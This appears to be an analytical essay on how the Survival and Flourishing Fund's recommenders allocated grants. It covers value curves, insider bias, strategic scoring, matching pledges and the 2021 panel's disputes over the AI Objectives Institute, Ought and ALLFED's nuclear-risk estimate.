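A hard-to-fake signal saves time, but it is much easier to get from people the recommender already knows. Mowshowitz asked himself whether his method created an insider-outsider problem and answered, "Oh, hell yes". He tried to correct for it as much as he could but doubted that he had done enough, and he does not explain how he did it.

Mowshowitz's preference for groups that are hard to assess does not solve the problem either. When a project puzzles most donors but makes sense to him, he often knows its field or its people. It may therefore be within his own network even if it is outside those of the large foundations.

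In 2021 he had described how the advantage arises. People who know insiders hear about SFF and learn what it takes to get a grant. A recommender who knows an applicant, or knows someone who does, can skip hours of checking. Insiders also make recommenders feel comfortable, because they seem likely to follow the community's unwritten rules. He noticed, for example, that much of the other recommenders' enthusiasm for the research organisation Ought seemed to come from knowing the people there, whom he did not know at all.

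By his count, which included Lightcone, more than half of the money in that round went to applications with explicit effective altruist branding in their titles. That does not prove favouritism, since such organisations may have applied in larger numbers or been better. Testing for favouritism would require comparing similar insiders and outsiders, including those that received nothing, but SFF's announcements cover only those that received money.

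In 2021 Mowshowitz withdrew from decisions on Lightcone and the Median Foundation because of conflicts of interest. He thought the Median recusal was completely necessary. He was at first unsure about the Lightcone one, but on reflection he agreed with it because he often wrote on LessWrong, a close friend was on the Lightcone team, and the organisation planned to make life easier for a group of people that included him.

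Recommenders who only know and like an applicant can still fund it, so an applicant does best when several recommenders think well of it and none is a close friend. Mowshowitz saw no way to change this without making things worse.

Constantin is much less troubled by funding people she knows. She agrees that wanting to fund one's friends is bias, but she considers firsthand experience of someone's trustworthiness strong evidence compared with what a recommender can quickly learn about a stranger from an application and a web search. She is happy to give bonus points to applicants she knows to be trustworthy, and she also likes to give outsiders their first grant if they can show results.

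She is right that it would be wasteful to ignore what one knows. But a recommender has this kind of evidence about only some applicants, and a stranger who would prove equally trustworthy gets no points. A panel can reduce the problem if its members know different people, since an applicant needs only one champion. Six recommenders from the same social circle would lack evidence about the same applicants.

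### After applicants had read the advice

When Mowshowitz published his advice in 2021, he knew that applicants might use it to fake what recommenders wanted to see. In 2024 he read many applications that asked for a lot of money, often far more than the organisation had ever spent. Many also told a legible story, with links to credible people and no obvious risks. He recognised his own advice in these applications. He wrote, "I do not regret my statements," but he had to change how he read applications.

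He went through his scores separately to check whether each request was reasonable for that organisation. He tried to reward modest requests without giving an advantage to aggressive ones. He also adjusted for whether an applicant wanted its whole budget from SFF or only part of it, how long the money was supposed to last, and whether the organisation planned to grow faster than is usually wise. More flexible value curves made these corrections easier to enter.

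He estimated that asking for more was still the right move for an applicant in 2024, but that it helped less than it had in 2021. It clearly backfired with at least one recommender.

It is hard to say how much of the change his article caused. Interest in AI safety had grown quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and nearly every organisation wanted to expand, so requests would have become larger even if nobody had read it. The combination of features he saw is better evidence of the article's influence, since it matched several items on his list. But applicants could have learned from any other funder to tell a reassuring story.

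The first item on the list, to apply at all, takes more work than it did in 2021. Stein-Perlman calls the 2026 form exceptionally long and says it deters promising projects, although a commenter used to US government health grants found it easy by comparison. An SFF organiser replied that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort applications, which would compete with careful ones for attention.

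AI has made polished applications much easier to produce, which is a serious concern. Constantin runs applications through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and discards incomplete ones. She also quickly checks that the applicant is a real person with a suitable background. For a research grant, that usually means having a doctorate and a post at a research institution, or being a student on the way to one. She acknowledges that checks like these can be unfair to people with unusual careers.

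## How recommenders turned judgments into numbers

A recommender's opinion of an applicant can direct money only after the recommender enters it as a value curve, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund called a "marginal value function" in 2021. Software calculates the sum for each applicant from these curves, so recommenders do not propose the sums themselves.

In 2021, recommenders set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and how far the line between them should bend. The line was straight by default. Mowshowitz thought this method was elegant because it forced people to be concrete and corrected some of their instincts about giving. But he often thought an applicant had good uses for a certain amount and only optional uses for more, and three numbers could not express that sudden drop in value.

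The imaginary applicant "hold" also had a curve, so it competed with the real applicants. If a recommender valued "hold" at 5, for example, they would not fund anything worth 4, and the money would go back to the funders. Choosing the number was hard because it depended on how well somebody else would spend the money later.

### What a larger request bought

A straight-line curve has the formula

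v(x) = v₀(1 − x/L)

where v₀ is the value of the first dollar, L is the last useful dollar, and x is how much the group has already received. Suppose funding stops when the value falls to half of v₀. This cut-off is an assumption for illustration, since the real one depends on the budgets, "hold" and the other applicants. Then x = L/2, so a group with L = $200,000 gets $100,000 and a group with L = $400,000 gets $200,000, although their first dollars are equally valuable. Moving the cut-off to any other fraction of v₀ would change both grants, but the second would still be twice the first.

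Suppose the second group can use only $200,000 but has persuaded the recommender to enter $400,000. The true value per dollar of its extra $100,000 falls from half of v₀ to zero, averaging a quarter of v₀. The same money would have been worth about half of v₀ per dollar if it had gone to other applicants near the cut-off, so the exaggeration wastes about half of what the extra money could have achieved.

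Applicants with modest funding needs had the opposite problem. A recommender who wanted to give $200,000 to a group that could use exactly that much had to bend the curve so that the value stayed high for longer and then fell steeply. The table applies the same cut-off to several curves, using illustrative formulas for the bent ones.

| Curve | Last useful dollar | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Straight: v₀(1 − x/L) | $200,000 | $100,000 |
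| Bent: v₀(1 − (x/L)⁴) | $200,000 | $168,000 |
| Sharply bent: v₀(1 − (x/L)²⁰) | $200,000 | $193,000 |
| Straight: v₀(1 − x/L) | $400,000 | $200,000 |

Mowshowitz disliked using an extreme bend to hit a particular amount. He called it a hack, and rather dishonest if one took the form seriously, because the bend was supposed to describe the applicant. He could enter a larger L instead, but that usually gave the group more than he intended. And if he honestly entered every dollar a group could use, he rewarded groups for claiming they could use a lot. He later thought the form had made at least one of his grants too small.

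### Curves made of straight segments

By 2024, recommenders could build a curve from several straight segments, as long as it never rose. Mowshowitz gives the example of an applicant, Acme, that should get $100,000 with very high priority and little or nothing beyond that. A recommender could draw a high, flat line up to $100,000 and put the rest at zero. Acme would get at most $100,000 from that recommender, whether it had asked for $100,000 or $500,000. He writes that under the old form, asking for $500,000 almost had to make the first $100,000 easier to get.

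The new form lets recommenders ignore an inflated request, but they still have to notice that it is inflated and decide at what funding level more money becomes less valuable.

The rule that curves may not rise causes a different problem. Suppose a project needs $300,000 to start and can do nothing with $50,000. Its true curve would begin near zero and rise later, which the software does not allow. The recommender has to spread the value evenly over the $300,000, and the project may end up with $50,000 it can't use. This may matter fairly often, because many projects need at least a year's money before they can start or expand, according to Stein-Perlman's *SFF is very suboptimal*.

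Recommenders also made mistakes with the more flexible form. Stein-Perlman writes that several times in 2026, a colleague's curves clearly did not represent the colleague's views, at least until he stepped in. One experienced recommender's curves all reached zero by $1.7 million, and that person extended some of them after Stein-Perlman objected. A commenter who might have been that recommender replied that the limit had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of Stein-Perlman's criticism. Stein-Perlman says most of the problems were more subtle than this one.

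The far end of a curve can matter even if the round's money never reaches it. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund reused the recommenders' curves to simulate what they would have done with an extra $5 million or $15 million, as a guide for other donors. METR would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and $990,000 of the next $10 million. Todd's doubts about the similar 2024 list also apply to this one. In 2021, Mowshowitz and his colleagues tried to fix clear mistakes everywhere but did not think hard about numbers that were unlikely to change a grant.

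### Rank order and real differences

Mowshowitz believed that honest estimates of how much good a dollar does should differ between organisations by orders of magnitude. But everyone on the 2021 panel roughly ranked the applicants and gave them numbers that were fairly close together, which he thought was mostly a way to seem reasonable or hedge their bets.

When the curves slope, entering values that are closer together than the recommender believes they are spreads the money too evenly, even if the ranking is right. Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to divide between two groups, and the value of an extra dollar to each falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. If the first dollar is worth 100 at one group and 10 at the other, the better group gets about $182,000 and the other gets $18,000. If the recommender enters 3 and 2 instead, the split is $120,000 and $80,000. That may be sensible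 for someone who distrusts their own estimates after a half-hour phone call, but then the curve no longer shows what they think a dollar would do.

Different recommenders' numbers cannot be compared, since one recommender's 10 may mean the same as another's 100. This did not affect the turns in 2021, because only a recommender's own curves determined where that recommender's money went. But it made it hard to give extra weight to an applicant that several people liked. Every formula Mowshowitz came up with for this gave recommenders strong reasons to distort their scores.

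The synthetic mean recommender still has to combine everyone's numbers. Suppose Ana scores a laboratory at 10 and a think tank at 5, while Ben scores the laboratory at 50 and the think tank at 100. Each scores their favorite twice as high as the other applicant, but a simple average gives the laboratory 30 and the think tank 52.5, so Ben's favorite ranks first because he used bigger numbers. If the software first divides Ben's scores by ten, the two applicants tie at 7.5.

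In its 2024 description, the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not specify whether the software did this kind of rescaling. In 2025 it wrote that it had weighted the curves to give each recommender equal influence, which suggests some such rescaling, but it did not publish the formula.

### Leaving a shared favourite for someone else

Late in a round, recommenders could see roughly where the money was going and how changing their scores would move it. When two of them liked the same applicant, each was tempted to let the other fund it, because funding it left less for their other priorities.

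For example, Ana and Ben each direct $100,000, and a research group, a journal and a school can each use $100,000. Ana and Ben both value the research group at 10 per dollar. Ana values the journal at 6 per dollar and the school at nothing, and Ben values them the other way around. If both score honestly, they split the cost of the research group and each have $50,000 left for their second choice.

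If Ana instead scores the research group below the journal, her whole budget goes to the journal and Ben pays for the research group alone. She gets everything she wanted, and the school gets nothing. If Ben also scores the research group below the school, they fund the journal and the school, and the research group they both liked best gets nothing. The table shows how much good each thinks the grants do, in millions of points.

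| | Ben scores honestly | Ben marks the group down |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana scores honestly** | Ana 1.3, Ben 1.3 | Ana 1.0, Ben 1.6 |
| **Ana marks the group down** | Ana 1.6, Ben 1.0 | Ana 0.6, Ben 0.6 |

Ana gains by marking the group down only if Ben does not do the same. If she expects him to mark it down, she is better off funding the group herself.

Mowshowitz wrote that such opportunities were abundant in 2021 and most tempting when a colleague was about to fund something he thought harmful. He decided to enter what he believed and trust the process for as long as he could, and he thought everyone else did too. All six recommenders would do better if they all scored honestly, and he attributed their honesty to a cooperative culture in which people cared more about the process than about moving money towards their favourites. A recommender who abused the process badly enough also risked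 a much smaller budget and no further invitations. But a slightly low score for a shared favourite looks just like honest doubt, so Mowshowitz could not have known for certain that everyone had scored honestly.

He proposed that SFF first fund the organisations that most recommenders would support if each were giving away all the money alone. Ana would then have less to gain from giving a low score, because one person on a panel of six could seldom remove an organisation's majority. SFF's descriptions of the 2024 and 2025 rounds do not include this step, though part of the money for a shared favourite can come through the synthetic mean.

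Recommenders also had a reason to adjust their scores to suit the funders. In 2021 Mowshowitz was unsure how much to follow his own values and how much to follow Tallinn's, since most of the money was Tallinn's. He thought the funders wanted some of both. Stein-Perlman argues in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* that recommenders compete to look good to the funders and so tend to recommend what the funders will like. Habryka replied that recommenders with different worldviews criticise each other's evaluations, whereas the staff of an ordinary foundation protect a shared reputation. Such criticism can expose a weak argument for a grant, but it is less likely to reveal that a recommender raised a score to please the person who sets the budgets.

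### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to ask for some or all of their money as a matching pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* says the aims include bringing in more donors and deferring somewhat to them on how much an organisation should get.

The applicant chooses a matching rate between 0.25 and 4, a baseline to receive as an ordinary grant, and a target for outside donations. In SFF's example, the Beta Institute wants a $35,000 baseline and hopes to raise $50,000 at a rate of 2, so its pledge can be at most $100,000. If it wins $20,000 in the round, the whole amount is an ordinary grant. If it wins $100,000, it gets the $35,000 baseline and a pledge of $65,000, for which it must raise $32,500.

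The software favours applicants who ask for a pledge, because their funding is supposed to bring in outside money. It first works out how much each organisation would get without matching and what that money is worth on the recommenders' curves. It then recalculates the value with the expected outside donations included. Dividing the second value by the first gives a "leverage multiplier". The software multiplies every recommender's curve for that organisation by this number and allocates the money again.

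The next table shows how this works for two groups that would each get $100,000 without matching and want all of it as a pledge. Their curves are straight lines that start at the same first-dollar value, but one reaches zero at $200,000 and the other at $1 million. The calculation assumes that both groups raise all the outside money and that the software credits all of it to the pledge.

| Matching rate | Outside money needed | Multiplier if curve ends at $200,000 | Multiplier if curve ends at $1 million |
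|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $25,000 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 1 | $100,000 | 1.33 | 1.89 |
| 0.25 | $400,000 | 1.33 | 3.95 |

At a rate of 0.25, for example, the second group would have $500,000 in total, worth an average of 0.75 v₀ per dollar. If v₀ is 1, that is 375,000 units of value, about 3.95 times the 95,000 that the $100,000 would be worth alone. The first group cannot use most of the outside money, so its multiplier stops at 1.33. Matching therefore gives organisations a new reason to convince recommenders that they could use a lot of money.

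It also makes a curve like Acme's ambiguous. A recommender may value every dollar after the first $100,000 at zero because the organisation could do nothing useful with more money, or because other donors should pay for the rest. The software would treat money from other donors as worthless in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund matches gifts that donors had already planned, and gifts from people who have never heard of the pledge, if the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. Its outline of the calculation mentions an adjustment for money that organisations fail to claim, but not one for donations they would have received anyway.

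The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 29 pledges for 2025, worth $8.83 million, and 22 of them have a rate of 1. The organisations would have to raise about $15.4 million to claim all 29 pledges in full. Four organisations that chose a rate of 0.25 account for $9.1 million of that: FAR AI, Lightcone, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Effective Institutions Project.

In 2026 recommenders could choose their own settings for the matching pledges. Stein-Perlman thinks matching is a fine idea but calls its implementation "a mess". He writes that the organisers explained the details only at the very end of the process, and he expects several recommenders left the settings at their defaults, which may be systematically wrong. An SFF organiser replied and corrected several of his other claims but did not address this one.

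## Disputes over harm and honesty in the 2021 round

In 2021, recommenders entered zero whether they thought an applicant useless or dangerous. A zero did not cancel out another recommender's support, so an applicant could still be funded if one recommender liked it enough. Mowshowitz thought this made it very easy for the panel to fund projects that the group as a whole considered harmful.

He used the problem's usual name, the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when several people can each take an action alone and must guess whether it would do good. The person with the most favourable guess is the most likely to act, but that guess is also the most likely to be too favourable. The chance that someone does harm by an honest mistake therefore grows with the number of people who can act.

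Suppose a project is harmful, and each recommender has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it worth funding. If six recommenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one wants to fund it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. With twelve recommenders, it is about 72%. If four of the six had to agree, the chance of funding the project would be about 0.1%.

Real recommenders talk to each other and share many beliefs, so their mistakes are not independent. Money was not short in 2021, but when it is, a mistaken recommender has to prefer the harmful project to many good ones.

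The same arithmetic applies if one person can block a grant. If each of six recommenders had a 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, and any of them could stop it, the panel would lose 47% of its good projects. Mowshowitz did not want to give each recommender a veto either. He thinks people are generally too ready to forbid things, though he sometimes defers to their objections. A few months earlier he had removed a note from a Covid-19 post because some people thought he should not draw attention to its subject, although he disagreed. But he thought the S-process went to the opposite extreme, because it barely distinguished "this isn't that great" from "this is actively terrible".

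Donors who give separately have the same problem and mostly don't notice it. One donor can fund something the others consider harmful and never hear their objections. On a panel, the objectors can at least try to change that donor's mind.

### An ultimatum and a veto

In 2021, recommenders prevented grants they thought harmful mainly by persuading one another not to make them. Some recommenders initially wanted to fund several organisations that others thought harmful, but many of those organisations got nothing. Mowshowitz attributed this to a spirit of cooperation and some aversion to risk.

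For extreme cases, recommenders also had what he calls "the ultimatum", though he does not explain what they would have threatened to do. He believed somebody would have used it if one particular organisation had been about to receive money, and possibly for one or two others. Nobody used it, and he was curious whether it would have worked.

The other check was the veto from the first half of 2021, which kept a grant off the published list without stopping the money. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to use it against one organisation that the panel funded and two more that came close to being funded, because people would have taken his silence for approval as long as he had the right to object. Others on the panel made similar observations, and all six agreed to give up the veto so that the list could be complete.

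His account fits the announcement for the second half of the year, in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund reused much of its earlier text but left out the veto.

The panel was right to give up the veto, which protected a recommender's reputation by hiding the grants that outsiders had most reason to examine. But the new list was still headed as "endorsed" recommendations, and it didn't show that a panel member thought one of the grants was harmful. Readers found out only because Mowshowitz wrote about it. SFF later adopted asterisks, which are a better solution because they show the dissent without hiding the grant.

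### Scoring below zero

Mowshowitz proposed that recommenders should be able to enter negative numbers for harmful projects, and that everyone on the panel should see them. Each colleague would then decide how much weight to give the objection. He also wanted the panel to distinguish between recommenders who had changed their own view of the project and those who were only allowing for someone else's objection.

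The distinction prevents double counting. Suppose Ana thinks a project is dangerous, and Ben lowers his score because he respects Ana. If Cai doesn't know Ben's reason, he sees two people with doubts and may defer to them, although only Ana has looked at the evidence.

Letting the software subtract negative scores automatically would be risky, because a recommender could veto a grant by entering minus one million. Recommenders also use different scales, so one might mean more alarm by minus ten than another does by minus 100. Letting the champion decide how much weight to give the scores avoids both problems, but a stubborn champion could still ignore everyone. Negative scores would therefore mostly help the panel find and discuss its most serious objections, which would still be useful because the panel had little meeting time and a zero didn't show that there was anything to discuss.

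Negative scores could have more effect now that SFF also distributes money by the average of all recommenders' curves. Suppose one of twelve recommenders values a project at 24 per dollar, eight value it at zero, and three think it harmful. If the three can enter only zero, the average is 2. If each enters −8, the average is zero and the project gets nothing from the synthetic mean recommender. SFF did not mention negative scores when describing the 2024 round, nor did Mowshowitz when describing how scoring had changed since 2021.

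### Which harms the panel took seriously

Negative scores would also have required recommenders to agree on what to count. The 2021 panel spent some time discussing whether scientific and economic progress is bad because it might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. They settled on treating progress as good but discounting its value because of this worry. They all thought work that specifically sped up AGI was harmful.

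The panel found it harder to agree on less direct harms. A grant might reward an organisation for past misbehaviour, spread information that should stay secret, or take up the time of people who could do something more important. EA organisations might pass money among themselves until nobody was responsible for the result. Mowshowitz also thought that paying for worthless work that looks good encourages more of it. The panel spent much more of its discussion on whether an organisation would do harm with its grant than on what other organisations would learn from the grant.

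He found such concerns hard to explain, which was one of his greatest frustrations. One other recommender shared many of them. Another said he always raised concerns they would never have anticipated. He accepts that some of his concerns may have been confused.

Neither Beth Barnes nor Oliver Habryka, the other named members of the panel, appears to have published an account of these arguments. Nor do the three recommenders named only for the first half of the year. Habryka's 2026 conversation with Chen is largely about his plans for a better funding platform and does not include a rival account of the 2021 disputes. Mowshowitz's account can otherwise be checked only against SFF's figures and the public replies from two organisations he discussed, the AI Objectives Institute and ALLFED.

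### The AI Objectives Institute

The AI Objectives Institute compares how markets and AI systems pursue goals, and looks for ways to improve both. It received $485,000 in the second half of 2021, about 5% of the round. It was the only funded organisation that Mowshowitz viewed as "an active negative", and the one he would have vetoed.

He agreed that some of its research, on making AI do what people actually want, was worthwhile. But he thought its leaders wanted to bring AI under "democratic control" and then use it to enforce their political agenda. He opposed that agenda and thought nobody should use AI to enforce any agenda. Some other recommenders had a milder worry, that the public would come to associate AI safety with one side in politics.

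A co-founder of the institute replied in the comments on Mowshowitz's article that the group was trying hard not to have a political agenda of that kind and was looking for advice from people with different politics. The co-founder thought the institute had probably explained itself badly, but acknowledged that Mowshowitz might have deep and reasonable criticisms, and offered to talk. Mowshowitz was willing to have a call, but said that their disagreement went beyond politics and that if the institute had no political agenda, its public statements were highly misleading.

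The institute later gave a fuller explanation. Its early statements had probably overemphasized the idea that markets produce bad results when they don't reward something people care about. The institute wanted to work out whether and how to add the missing incentives, and did not conclude that anyone should abolish markets.

The early statements said too little about how such interventions go wrong. For example, a regulator who rewards a measurable target may get the target without the result it was meant to represent. The institute saw a close parallel with AI systems that pursue badly chosen objectives. People on the left and right disagree about economic policy partly because they differ on how often markets and governments fail. The institute hoped to reduce both kinds of failure. It tried not to take sides on which goals society should pursue, though it might take positions on how society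 should choose them.

This reply weakens the charge that the institute wanted to impose a particular programme, and it includes a partial concession that readers could have got that impression. It does not settle whether the work was harmful. Someone who distrusts any attempt to steer AI or markets towards collectively chosen goals would still object to the institute's aims, even as more carefully described.

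Another reader thought the grant was a poor use of money but not obviously harmful. A different reader pointed out that a market consists of people making voluntary trades and, unlike an AI system, has no code in which a designer can change the objective. A market goes wrong when people who each pursue their own interests cannot reach an outcome that would be better for all of them. If that is right, the institute's approach might not work but would not be dangerous.

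Mowshowitz did not link to the institute, because he avoids directing attention to things he considers harmful. He had given only a brief, hostile summary of its work when a reader asked him to at least describe it. This was unfair to readers, who had to look up the institute themselves before they could judge a serious accusation.

Later recommenders continued to fund the institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $538,000 for it in 2024, including $419,000 from the Fairness Track. That was the track's largest recommendation and nearly a fifth of its money. The Main Track gave it nothing, and neither did the Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz was a recommender.

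The remaining $119,000 came from the synthetic mean recommender and was the largest amount it gave any organisation that year. A few very high scores can raise an average, and no score can pull it below zero, so this does not show that the institute was popular across the panel. The lack of funding from two tracks may reflect objections to the institute or just a preference for other applicants. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed another $312,000 for the institute.

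### Ought

Mowshowitz nearly made a similar accusation against Ought, which was building research tools on GPT-3. He expected the tools to speed up routine parts of research, such as classifying data and suggesting questions, but not the hard thinking. So he thought they would be much more useful to people who wanted to publish more papers, or to keep putting more computing power into the same kinds of AI system, than to people trying to discover something new.

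He also worried that researchers might start writing papers to suit Ought's tools, because the tools would also evaluate papers. And if scientists came to depend on an assistant whose workings nobody understood, he thought, its mistakes would be very hard to find and repair.

The other recommenders trusted the people at Ought to look for projects that did good, avoid ones that did harm, and keep AI safety in mind. Mowshowitz dropped his opposition because they disagreed with him, and Ought received $542,000.

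He later learned that he had missed much of the point of the project. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, explained to him that Ought was testing in practice one of Paul Christiano's ideas for making AI safe. Christiano's hypothesis was that people can break a very large task into many small ones, each of which somebody could solve in a limited time, such as an hour of thinking. If machine learning systems can do the small tasks, and each one does what people want, the combined system might do the large task safely.

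After the explanation, part of Mowshowitz thought the idea might work, and part of him thought it rested on a fundamental confusion. He wrote that he still would not be surprised to learn that Ought did more harm than good. But his first objection had been to a tool for writing papers faster, and he had not weighed it against what the research might contribute to AI safety. If he could have blocked the money early in the round, he might have done so without knowing the main argument for the grant.

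### Raising money from founders and heirs

Two applicants sought funding to persuade rich people to donate. One planned to ask company founders to pledge future donations, and the other planned to approach heirs to fortunes. Mowshowitz, who does not name the applicants, calls their plans "explicit pyramid schemes".

His objection was mainly ethical. He is suspicious whenever people decide that the best way to do good is to get more money or power for people like themselves. He expected those who ran the plans to be seeking influence over the rich, like advisers at a royal court. He thought the work would make them care more about power even if they started with good intentions. He also expected most of the donations to go to causes that did not matter, and most of the rest to organisations that only appeared to work on causes that did.

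As he remembers it, his colleagues mostly did not share these concerns, but they concluded that the plans would not bring in enough useful money to justify the cost. Suppose a campaign raises $10 for every dollar it spends, and 5% of the donations go to work that the panel values. Each dollar spent then produces 50 cents of useful giving. The campaign breaks even only if the share reaches 10%.

The panel funded neither plan. Mowshowitz liked the result but not the reasoning, because the same calculation could have favoured a more profitable plan. He wrote that the panel had been willing to play the role he saw as the villain's.

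The panel in the first half of the year had reached a different conclusion about at least one such project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $291,000 for Generation Pledge, which asks heirs to promise part of their inheritance to charity. The panel and the money were different, so the two decisions are not necessarily inconsistent. But they suggest that SFF had no general rule against approaching heirs that would have protected it from the danger Mowshowitz saw.

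Readers challenged Mowshowitz on this point more than on most others. One wrote that many entrepreneurs outside EA plan to get rich first and do good later because nobody will fund them at the start. Elon Musk, for example, founded smaller companies before he could attempt rockets and electric cars. Mowshowitz replied that building a company creates something useful along the way, and that organisations which exist only to gather money and power corrupt their members much faster.

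Another reader suggested that such dangers might be practical problems, serious mainly for people who devote themselves entirely to gaining power. Mowshowitz thought they were unavoidable at any scale, though he accepted that money and power are valuable and that people have to find a balance. He offered no evidence about how often fundraisers drift from their original goals, so the panel had little reason to reject a plan on his argument alone. It could, however, have estimated more carefully where the money would go.

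### Why ALLFED divided the panel

The longest dispute he describes concerned the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). A large nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, in which soot in the atmosphere blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. ALLFED looks for cheap ways to produce enough calories for everyone under such conditions, and tries to get others to prepare. The methods have to work on a huge scale at short notice, even if the food is unpleasant.

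Several other applicants wanted to prevent nuclear war, including one that proposed a show called *Radioactive Road Tripping*. Mowshowitz thought the goal was worthy but that their plans would only "raise awareness", and none came close to getting money. ALLFED seemed different to him because it had noticed a problem that almost nobody was working on, and his rough calculation suggested that even a small chance of success made it a very good investment.

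The panel raised four concerns:

- **Capacity.** Could ALLFED hire and manage enough good people to spend a large grant well, or did most of its value come from one person?
- **Amateurism.** Now that ALLFED had founded the field, should professionals take over?
- **Feasibility.** Would its food technologies work?
- **Honesty.** Had it exaggerated the good it could do?

Mowshowitz agreed that ALLFED's capacity was a fair question, though one could ask it of every applicant. Because of how SFF allocates money, the most generous estimate of that capacity had the most influence on the grant. He rejected the second concern because, although academics were studying the problem, he thought their solutions were more expensive and harder to carry out in an emergency. He shared his colleagues' doubts about feasibility, which they never resolved.

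There was also an argument for giving ALLFED a "hindsight grant" for its past work. Founding a valuable new field is risky and rarely rewarded, so such a grant might encourage others to try, even if the panel expected little from ALLFED's future work. Mowshowitz added that the person who founds a field deserves some trust about what to do next.

### The complaint about the nuclear-war estimate

Concerns about honesty began with a general impression that ALLFED was not rigorous enough. When the panel looked for specifics, it found a complaint about how ALLFED had estimated the annual probability of nuclear war.

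As Mowshowitz describes the complaint, ALLFED had averaged a range of estimates of the chance of war and used that average for every future year. But if war does not come, people should gradually shift credence from the high estimates to the low ones. ALLFED had not made this adjustment, and had not corrected its work when somebody pointed this out.

A reader of his article gave an example. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, and does not change over time. The best estimate for next year is the average, 10.5%. Using that figure for each of ten years gives a total risk of

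1 − (1 − 0.105)¹⁰ ≈ 67%.

The correct method works out the ten-year risk for each possibility and then takes the average:

½(1 − 0.8¹⁰) + ½(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ ½(0.893) + ½(0.096) ≈ 49%.

The reader miscalculated the second figure as 45%. The first method wrongly treats the years as independent. If the first nine years are peaceful, the true annual risk is probably 1%, so the tenth year is much less dangerous than the initial average suggested.

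By Bayes' rule, the credence in the 20% figure after ten peaceful years is

0.8¹⁰ / (0.8¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 11%.

The estimate for the following year is then 0.11 × 20% + 0.89 × 1%, or about 3%. The table shows the same calculation for other periods.

| Years | Total risk, using 10.5% every year | Correct total risk | Credence in the 20% figure after that many peaceful years | Estimate for the following year |
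|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 36% | 26% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 67% | 49% | 11% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 89% | 59% | 1% | 1.3% |

The error always exaggerates the total risk if the possible annual risks differ, but it can be tiny. If the two possibilities are 1% and 0.1%, the first method gives 5.4% over ten years and the correct one gives 5.3%. A peaceful decade is likely in both cases, so it is only weak evidence of which is true. The same reader thought using a constant annual risk was fine for the next few decades, because people in 2021 already knew that nuclear war was rare. For the period up to 2100, they guessed that it might make a difference of 2 to 10 percentage points.

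### Denkenberger's reply

David Denkenberger of ALLFED first replied that the group did not consider this a mistake, and that there were smart people on both sides. He said the number came from a published "fault tree" analysis, which estimates the chance of each step that would lead to an accidental war and combines those estimates. In such a war, one side would wrongly believe it was under attack and "retaliate".

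Two of the steps had never happened. Officials had never escalated a false alarm to a missile attack conference, and leaders had never decided to launch because of one. The analysts had already used this record by starting with every probability as equally likely, then adjusting for the number of times the step could have happened but did not. If something has not happened in n opportunities, this method gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2) for its probability, so 98 opportunities without a launch would give 1%. Denkenberger argued that lowering the final estimate again because of the same peaceful years would count the evidence twice.

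He agreed that people who start with a high estimate should lower it as peaceful years pass. One of his co-authors had done so in a separate model and got a similar result. He added that the fault tree covered only accidental war between the United States and Russia. It left out deliberate attacks, the accidental explosion of a weapon, and wars involving China, so the full risk could be higher. And reversing the conclusion that ALLFED's work was worth funding would require setting the three to five most important inputs to their pessimistic extremes all at once.

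His point about double counting is sound for the years the analysis covers, but it does not address the complaint about future years. Even a good estimate of next year's risk should fall if a decade passes without war, and a calculation of total risk has to allow for this in advance.

But the mistake affected the panel's opinion of ALLFED much more than it affected the decision. If the estimated benefit is proportional to the risk of war, replacing 67% with 49% would reduce the benefit by about a quarter. A project that had looked ten times as good as the alternatives would still look more than seven times as good. Mowshowitz had done his own calculation without ALLFED's numbers, and others on the panel had also found the work clearly worth funding.

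### How much to punish a mistake

Mowshowitz considered whether ALLFED's refusal to correct the estimate made it less trustworthy, and penalized it only moderately. He thought most scientists would have missed the problem, which he had noticed immediately because this kind of reasoning is his greatest strength. History is also harder to interpret when a war would have killed many of the people who might now be counting the years without one.

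He also thought grantmakers should share responsibility for impact estimates that are too high, because they ask applicants for a number and reward the highest. A correction would have hurt ALLFED, which would have had to lower its main figure for a technical reason that nobody was applying to its competitors. He suspected that critics would then have used the correction as proof that ALLFED had inflated its claims. He expected to find errors at least as bad in the work of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, or Open Philanthropy.

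This is a good reason to compare ALLFED with other applicants rather than with an ideal, but a weaker excuse for leaving a known error in place, since donors who cannot check the mathematics rely on organisations to correct it. Mowshowitz suspected that some of his colleagues disliked an outsider making such a large claim. His explanation deserves some caution, because he admitted that his description was "somewhat uncharitable" and none of them has given their side.

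The panel broadly agreed to fund ALLFED despite the dispute. ALLFED received $979,000, the third-largest total in the round and more than five times the $175,000 it had received in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz believed the doubts had substantially reduced the grant.

### The correction and the later grant

Denkenberger contacted Mowshowitz after the article appeared. After their long phone calls, ALLFED lowered its estimate by accounting for the peaceful years since the fault tree's data ended and by letting the annual risk fall further in future years if there was still no war. To avoid overstating its case, it left out deliberate war between the United States and Russia and conflict with China. Denkenberger reported that preparing food supplies still compared very well with work on AGI safety.

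Mowshowitz, who had also corresponded with the person who first raised the complaint, was satisfied that ALLFED had not understood the error and had acted in good faith. The panel could not have known this when it set the grant. A few hours of talking with Denkenberger during the round might have produced a corrected number and avoided much of the argument about honesty.

Mowshowitz added a note about the correction in March 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. He was by then more interested in nuclear risks than he had been a year earlier, and he still considered ALLFED the best long-term way he knew to reduce the damage from a nuclear war.

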